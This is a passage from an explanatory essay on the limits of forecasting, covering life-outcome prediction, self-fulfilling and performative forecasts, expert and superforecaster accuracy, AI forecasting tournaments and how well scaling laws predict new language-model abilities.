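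No team did well. The best prediction of school grades had an R² of 0.19, although the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. The best entries were only modestly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went to ask the families what had happened. They interviewed 40 of them, and deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer in each case knew neither the grades nor the prediction. To organise what they heard, they split a model's average squared error into two parts:

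E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + E[(E[*Y*|*X*] − *f*(*X*))²].

*Y* is the child's grade average, *X* is the data the model has about the child, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The term E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] measures how much grade averages vary among children with identical data. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no model can remove it without different data. The other term, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true mean of *Y* for children with those data.

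Many of the stories illustrated irreducible error. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a boy called Charles (the names are pseudonyms), but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and in the term that counted he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out and ordered him back upstairs. A girl called Bella was doing well until her father died, and she later dropped out of school. The survey had largely missed the elderly neighbour and the grandparents who helped another girl, Lola, do better than the model had predicted.

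"Irreducible" here means that the error could not be reduced with these data. A survey could have asked Lola at age nine who looked after her before school, so better data could have reduced that part of the error. But no survey could have asked Charles about the basement at that age, because that part of his life had not happened yet.

Learning error was hard to avoid because the teams had data on only 2,121 families. Even if an expert had cut the list to 1,000 facts, a model that considered them only singly and in pairs would have had 500,500 numbers to estimate. Collecting more facts about each child reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error unless the number of children also grows.

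The interviews don't show how much each cause contributed. A child's grades are easy to explain in hindsight, and many children lose a parent and stay in school. But low accuracy was not limited to the six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average.

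A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But the complicated models did little better than simple ones. For height, the child's sex and height at age nine predicted the result just as well. Across all the outcomes, the median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

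Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on a sample of about 2,000 families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better. But in one case they cite, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, largely because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children.

### People who react to the forecast

Nobody told Bella or Charles what the models had predicted. When people do hear a forecast, they may change their plans, which makes the forecast more or less likely to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton discussed this effect, called reflexivity, in a 1936 essay on why deliberate actions have unanticipated consequences. His other explanations included ignorance, mistaken reasoning and paying attention only to immediate results, but he thought predictions posed a special problem in human affairs because people can respond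 to them.

In 1948, Merton gave the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits, as banks do. A false rumour that it is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Anyone who believed the rumour will think events proved it right.

A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that make it false. If officials warn that a reservoir will be empty by August and people use less water in response, the reservoir may still have water in September. The forecast would then be wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened without the warning.

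In 1976, economists were using statistical relationships from the past to forecast the effects of new government policies. The economist Robert Lucas objected that people's past behaviour reflected the policies they expected, so a new policy could change those relationships.

Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. People expect 2% inflation because that has long been the average. In years when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, unemployment is 4%. An economist who studies these years will find that unemployment equals 6% minus half of inflation, and so tells the government that permanent inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. Unemployment does fall to 3% at first, but once people come to expect 6% inflation, it returns to 5%, and the country is left with higher inflation.

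The economist's formula fitted the past perfectly, and more data from the same years would not have revealed the problem. Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and beliefs instead, since these might stay the same when the policy changed. That can help, but the forecaster must know how people form their beliefs, which is often the hardest thing to measure.

### Chasing the traffic

Computer models can also change what they predict. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Model owners often respond to such changes by retraining their models on new data, and the paper examines when this works.

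Imagine a website that predicts how long it will take to cross a bridge in the morning rush hour. It simply repeats the previous day's time. If the forecast is long, some drivers take another route, and the crossing is quicker. Suppose that each extra minute in the forecast shortens the actual crossing by half a minute, so that a forecast of *p* minutes produces a crossing of 60 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 40 is then exactly right, because 60 − 20 = 40. Now suppose that drivers react three times as strongly, and the crossing takes 100 − 1.5*p* minutes. A forecast of 40 is right again. But if the website starts at 38 in both cases, it gives these forecasts:

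| Day | Forecast if drivers react weakly (minutes) | Forecast if drivers react strongly (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 41 | 43 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 29.9 |

With the weak reaction, the gap between the website's forecast and 40 halves every day. With the strong reaction, the gap grows by half every day, even though the right answer never changes and nothing about the road is random.

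Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 40 performatively stable. In general, let *θ* stand for the settings of a model, D(*θ*) for the data that arise when people act on that model, and ℓ for the size of its errors. The settings *θ*\* are stable if

*θ*\* = argmin_*θ* E_(*Z*∼D(*θ*\*)) ℓ(*Z*; *θ*).

A model is stable if no other settings would have given smaller errors on the data it helped to produce, so retraining gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach one.

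### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) challenged this argument by showing that if a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public one can also exist, as long as the outcome stays within limits and varies smoothly with the published forecast. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts the same year.

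The bridge shows how the proof works. Suppose the crossing always takes between 10 and 90 minutes, whatever the website says:

1. If the website says 10, the crossing takes 10 minutes or more, so the forecast is right or too low.
2. If it says 90, the crossing takes 90 minutes or less, so the forecast is right or too high.
3. As the forecast rises from 10 to 90, the actual time changes smoothly, without jumps.
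4. The forecast therefore can't go from too low to too high without being exactly right somewhere in between.

The proof shows that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. But it doesn't help anyone find the right number, which would require knowing how people will react to forecasts that nobody has made yet.

There may also be several forecasts that would come true if published. Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers withdraw their money on an ordinary day, but all of them will withdraw if they expect more than 30% of the others to do so. A trusted newspaper will then be right whether it predicts that 5% will withdraw or that 100% will. Knowing everything about the bank and its customers isn't enough to determine the correct forecast, because the outcome depends on which forecast the newspaper prints.

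If a small change in a forecast can abruptly change how people react to it, there may be no single right forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of an event whose probability depends on the forecast. If the forecaster states a probability *p* of 50% or less, the event happens with probability *p* plus one percentage point. If *p* is above 50%, it happens with probability *p* minus one point. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it will be right on average. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts by randomizing in this way, even when reactions change abruptly, provided that the outcomes stay within limits and there are enough cases to learn from.

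Such forecasts can be useless. The mixed forecast has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Someone who always says 0% gets a much better score, 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time. That forecaster knows nothing more about the event, and scores well by preventing it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) likewise points out that stable models can be far from the most accurate ones. So when people react to forecasts, forecasters can score well by influencing events as well as by knowing about them.

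Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by saying what will follow from each possible action. The website could publish how long the crossing takes with 3,000 cars on the bridge and with 5,000. Drivers can react however they like without making either figure wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that such forecasts can be both stable and as accurate as possible. The proof requires that the forecast affects the outcome only through people's actions, and that every action has some chance of happening. But a driver deciding when to leave home still has to guess how many others will use the bridge.

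### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that history is unpredictable even if nobody reacts to the predictions. His argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

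Popper defended the second step by arguing that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow, because anyone who could write out next year's theory would already have it. He extended this argument to machines and whole societies, none of which can calculate their own future results before reaching them.

A historian in 1930 who wanted to forecast the politics of 1950 would have had to anticipate nuclear weapons, which depended on physics that no one had discovered yet. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Less than twelve years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

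But people can know quite a lot about a discovery before anyone makes it. In 1871, the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of three unknown elements, and chemists found all three within 15 years. The scientists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 expected to need 15 years to read human DNA, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They knew roughly when they would finish without knowing what they would find. Forecasters could also use cost trends to predict that solar panels would get cheaper, without predicting any of the inventions that would make them cheaper.

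The conclusion is also too broad. Knowledge influences some parts of history much more than others, and Popper's argument doesn't apply to the parts that new discoveries don't affect. He accepted this. He was arguing against people, such as Marxists, who claimed to have found laws that determine where history is going, and he allowed that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Like Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligent systems, Popper's argument rules out predicting everything but doesn't establish how much we can predict. It is strongest against detailed forecasts of a world that depends on discoveries of an unfamiliar kind.

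### The recessions that economists missed

Economists rarely predict recessions, even though recessions don't usually depend on new science and economists have far more data on them than anyone had on nuclear physics in 1930. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast of private economists had predicted only five of the 153 recessions in that period, and official forecasters did no better.

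This record sounds worse than it is, partly because recessions are uncommon. They occurred in roughly one in ten of the sample's 1,450 or so country-years. The economists were also forecasting growth, and the best single forecast of growth can be positive even when the risk of a recession is high. If an economist expects growth of 1.5% and the typical error is two percentage points, the chance that the economy will shrink is about 23%. The evidence available a year ahead may seldom justify forecasting a fall in output. To judge the economists fairly, we would need the probabilities they gave for a recession and a baseline to compare them with.

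The record also omits recessions that governments prevented. If a central bank foresees a recession and prevents it by cutting interest rates, the forecast looks like a false alarm. So the recessions that do happen are more likely to be ones that nobody foresaw, or that nobody could stop.

Neither point excuses the later errors. An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters kept underestimating the depth of a recession until the year was almost over, when much of the evidence was already in. Forecasters also missed strong booms, so An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be reluctant to absorb news, whether good or bad. If so, part of the failure comes from the forecasters rather than from how hard the economy is to predict.

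### What holds steady

Some social forecasts succeed because the things that shape people's behaviour change slowly. The political scientist Yascha Mounk notes that his colleagues can predict very accurately how members of the US Congress will vote on a bill from their party, past votes and biggest donors. But in 2016 political scientists foresaw neither Brexit nor the rise of Donald Trump. A leading theory held that party elites effectively choose the presidential candidates, yet Trump won the Republican nomination with hardly any support from them. Mounk thinks social scientists are now making the same mistake about AI by relying on recent data at a time of abrupt change.

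In societies, as with Spain's electricity demand, averages are easier to predict than individual cases. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average outcome well even when its members differ widely. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of its customers will die next year, unless an epidemic or a war affects many of them at once.

The age structure of a population is among the most predictable facts about a society, since everyone who will be 40 in twenty years is already alive. Suppose a country has a million 20-year-olds, and demographers expect 98% of them to reach 40. If only 97% do, the forecast is off by about 1%, leaving aside migration. But the children who will be ten in twenty years have not been born yet, so their number is harder to forecast. If the birth rate turns out 20% lower than expected, the forecast for that group will be 25%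 too high.

Forecasts of total population combine both kinds of uncertainty. In 1958, the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. This is impressive, although continuing the growth rate of the 1950s would have given a similar figure. Birth rates can also change suddenly. American demographers in the 1930s expected them to stay low and did not foresee the baby boom after the Second World War. Once those children were born, though, demographers could tell decades in advance roughly when they would retire.

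## How much of the error comes from the forecasters?

The American demographers who missed the baby boom may have reasoned badly, or nobody in the 1930s could have foreseen it. Giving many forecasters the same questions can help separate these cases. If some forecasters do much better than the rest, the rest made errors they could have avoided. If none of them can get past the same level of accuracy, the events themselves are probably hard to predict.

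If one forecaster clearly beats the rest over many questions, the rest could have done better. But equally bad results don't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable, because the forecasters may just lack the same information, like people guessing at trick coins they aren't allowed to examine.

### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts for about twenty years, from the mid-1980s, from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 of these people. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as a change of government or a rise in a country's debt, usually one to five years ahead. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

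The experts themselves were responsible for much of this error. Even the best of them accounted for no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes, on a measure similar to explained variance. Using only past data, simple rules that continued each country's recent trend accounted for 25–30%, and formal statistical models accounted for 47%. Experts who drew on many ideas also did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

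Experts in this study beat random guessing, but they struggled to beat base rates (how often such events usually happen), and specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common summary that the study showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

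IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a larger test from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams answered nearly 500 forecasting questions about world affairs, mostly looking less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team beat IARPA's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters".

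About 70% of the superforecasters stayed in the top 2% of volunteers from one year to the next, many more than if they had got there by luck alone. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). So on questions of this kind, some people could foresee much of what ordinary forecasters missed at ten months. Part of the gap may be because the project put its best forecasters in teams together. A training course of about an hour also improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

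### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Neither study shows much about forecasts decades ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in the first study fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. They knew of no evidence that anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

The 2023 study tested this on questions that gave forecasters a fair chance. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked experts and generalists how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. These things change slowly, and the researchers kept only variables on which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. The lower limit matters because always predicting "no change" would look like skill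 if almost nothing changed.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons on the topics where specialists had no advantage in short-term forecasts. By the test above, some of the generalists' error about nuclear weapons was avoidable, even in forecasts made decades ahead. The result on borders is harder to interpret, because the specialists may have lacked knowledge that would have helped, or no such knowledge may have existed.

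Long-range forecasts also require arithmetic that people find difficult. If an event has a probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others leave the risk for the century at 1%. Tetlock and colleagues think that many people first judge how aggressive or unstable a country is, then turn that impression into a probability that barely changes with the length of the forecast period. A forecaster who gives a country a 50% chance of changing within five years should give it 75% within ten and 97% within 25, if the risk stays constant. Someone who says 50%, 60% and 60% is inconsistent, but may be more accurate than the consistent forecaster if the original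 50% was far too high.

This evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think as limitations. Twenty-five years of forecasts can also cover only a few independent events. When they tested how the result would change if history had gone differently, they found that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

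### Social scientists against simple rules

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether researchers could predict the things they study. In 2020, 86 teams forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, for the next twelve months. Every team received the same 39 months of past data. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple rules: predict the historical average, let the last value drift at random as it had in the past, or extend a straight line.

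The scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the twelve measures. They beat the public on four and were no better on the other eight. Six months later, 120 teams used the extra data to forecast the remaining months, and they beat all three rules on five measures. But their errors on polarization were still about twice as large as the straight line's.

Experts, the public and simple rules mostly ended up close together, which suggests that better judgement wouldn't have helped much. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was also among the winners of the second, whereas most superforecasters stayed at the top from year to year. Still, some errors were avoidable, because teams did better if they used simpler models, relied on past data and had published on the subject. The period was also unusually hard to forecast, because it was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic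 and nearly all the teams' data came from before it.

### Where avoidable errors come from

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own projects to go better than similar projects usually do. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. People plan by imagining the steps of the work. They leave out interruptions such as illnesses and broken computers, at least one of which is quite likely to happen even though each is unlikely.

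Large projects overrun in much the same way. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. The average overrun differed enormously between types of project:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Large dams | 75% |
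| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Optimism can't be the whole explanation, since the people who build solar farms are presumably as optimistic as those who build dams. Flyvbjerg points out that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders soon learn how long each one takes, whereas a dam is useless until the whole structure is finished. He also thinks promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Critics such as the engineer Peter Love reply that many overruns look large only because researchers measure them from estimates made before the design was final.

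People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they can see the numbers. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the right answer was around 22,000. About two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that. People seem to add roughly the latest increase for each year instead of multiplying. A computer can avoid this mistake, but someone still has to judge whether the growth will continue.

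A detailed scenario seems more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's typical answer was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

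Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Each step seems likely, but the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

This calculation can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, because there may be several routes to it. If a second, independent scenario leads to the same outcome and also has a 33% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 55%. Someone who wants to make an outcome look improbable can split one route into many steps, give each a modest probability and ignore the other routes.

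Forecasters may also have reasons to be bold or vague. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys from 2002 to 2005 and found that the one with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst overall record. An economist who predicts a crash every year will be right eventually, and people are likely to remember the success. Vague forecasters can avoid being wrong at all. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

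### The outside view

Kahneman once belonged to a group in Israel that was writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. He asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long similar groups had taken. The expert said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, but he had not thought of this when making his own estimate. The group finished eight years later.

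Kahneman called this second method the outside view. The forecaster finds a group of similar past cases, known as a reference class, takes its average or spread as the starting point, and then adjusts for what is special about the new case. British transport officials adopted the method in 2004, using Flyvbjerg's data. The promoters of a railway had to add 40% to their cost estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

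The weak point is the choice of reference class. Suppose a company offers to build a small nuclear reactor for $1 billion from identical factory-made parts. The average overruns in the table suggest a final cost of $2.2 billion if we count it as a nuclear plant, but $1.01 billion if we group it with solar farms, which are also built from identical factory-made units. Both classes are reasonable, and we can't tell which is right until companies have built several such reactors.

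It's even harder to find a reference class for something with no close precedent. Someone forecasting the effects of advanced AI could compare it to electricity, to nuclear weapons or to the appearance of humans among the other apes, and would get very different answers. Discussion may not resolve such differences. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds in four months.

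### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems offer a new version of the test, because they can read far more than any person and don't share all our habits of thought. In 2023, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus were not significantly better than answering "50%" to everything. Since then, Metaculus has regularly compared a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of professional human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. If the bots give the actual outcome a probability *b* and the professionals give it *p*, the bots score

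100 × ln(*b*/*p*).

Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.3, a difference of well under 1%, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found far too small to distinguish from luck. A team of all 274 bots scored −12. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. But the Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants,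 for the first time, and that other bots came second and fifth.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar change. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

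The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the comparison set constantly improving AI against old human forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is fair. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

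*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. Entrants could generally see the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest to doing so, with Brier scores 0.017 and 0.022 better than the market's, respectively.

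These results are weak evidence that human and AI forecasters have come close to the limit of what anyone could know. Half of these questions already had a market probability within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to improve on the market. The human and AI forecasts are also not independent. Basic AI models that couldn't see the market's forecast did barely better than answering "50%" every time, so much of the models' apparent skill came from the people who trade on those markets. If humans and machines start from the same market forecast and read the same news, their accuracy could stall at the same level because they lack the same facts.

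### Where the machines still fail

Conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens, are more useful to governments than plain predictions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Experts at the institute told the blog's author that they expected this ability to improve gradually. They wouldn't guess how it now compared with that of the average smart person, but thought it was still worse than that of top superforecasters.

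Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. The best model at choosing which of four possible methods was behind an advance, GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time. But when the models had to predict whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, none was right more than 53% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. All six also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4.

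These results probably understate how well the models can forecast. The models did about as badly on the yes-or-no questions about advances published before their training data ended, which suggests that predicting the future wasn't the only difficulty. Many of the questions whose correct answer was "no" were made by altering the description of a real finding, so a model had to notice small differences in wording. The results on dates are biased too, as in Mullins's study of old technology forecasts, because the researchers asked only about advances that had appeared by March 2026, which leaves out the predictions that were most clearly too early.

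More important for long-range forecasting, AI systems have had nearly all their successes on questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment notes in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data. Researchers can't easily test long-range forecasts by asking a model to "forecast" the 1990s, because its training data includes what happened.

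### Predictions that may never sharpen

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some predictions about people will stay poor no matter how good the machine is. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1964 claim that nobody can fully explain past events or predict the next one in a sufficiently complex system. One of Sunstein's examples is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods, their moods and the weather on the morning they meet. Each of these depends on other things that nobody records.

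He concedes that an AI system that knew "everything about everything" might succeed. So his argument is about missing data, and it doesn't show that human lives are random. He also accepts that AI systems may give accurate ranges of probability and that better systems may narrow them, but he thinks the ranges for some questions will never narrow very much.

The Fragile Families Challenge, one of his examples, supports him up to a point, since all the teams did poorly. But they all had the same data. An AI system with access to a teenager's messages and school records would have much more information, and how much better it could forecast has to be tested, because it can't be deduced from Hayek's argument.

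The tournaments can't yet answer this question either, because AI systems caught up with superforecasters only in 2026 and it is too early to tell whether they are levelling off or will overtake them. If AI systems go on to beat superforecasters by a wide margin on social and political questions, then much of today's error comes from the forecasters. If they stay near the superforecasters' level on these questions, even with better data and while improving at other tasks, that would support Sunstein's view.

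## Can developers foresee what a new AI model will do?

The companies that build AI systems have trouble forecasting what the next system will do, even though AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. They have advantages most forecasters lack. They choose the design and the training data, and they can train cheap small versions before an expensive large one. They can use the small versions to predict a large model's average error on text very accurately, but its particular abilities are harder to predict, and its behavior is harder still.

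### What a scaling law forecasts

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives that token a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if it always gives it 25%.

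A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in more common symbols is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data.

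In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Other researchers later disputed the exact values, but they are good enough for an illustration:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
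| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

Training the larger model takes about 100 times as much computing power, since the computing power needed is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. The typical probability it assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

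But a developer can't tell from "16% instead of 14%" whether the model will be able to add two numbers, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of these answers from 1% to 99%. It can now add almost perfectly, but this improvement lowers its average loss by only about 0.00005.

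### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew early attention to this problem. They argued that scaling laws encourage companies to build larger models by making the overall improvement predictable, but that nobody can anticipate the specific abilities that come with it. They compared this to the difference between forecasting a season's average weather and forecasting a single day's.

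Their best-known example is three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who extrapolated from the smallest versions would have concluded that these models couldn't learn to add.

Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so its developers may not know about an ability until a user happens to ask for it. One company adapted GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game, and players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

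In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. They called these abilities emergent and inferred that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. One is the ability to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing because it was larger, without the major design change they had proposed. In this case, even GPT-3's own developers misjudged what a larger model could do.

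### Do the jumps come from the way researchers keep score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of measure. If a task requires *k* correct steps in a row, each with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, then the chance of getting the whole task right is *p*^*k*. For a task with ten steps, this gives:

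| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% accuracy per step would have about a 90% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, which would make it look unable to do the task.

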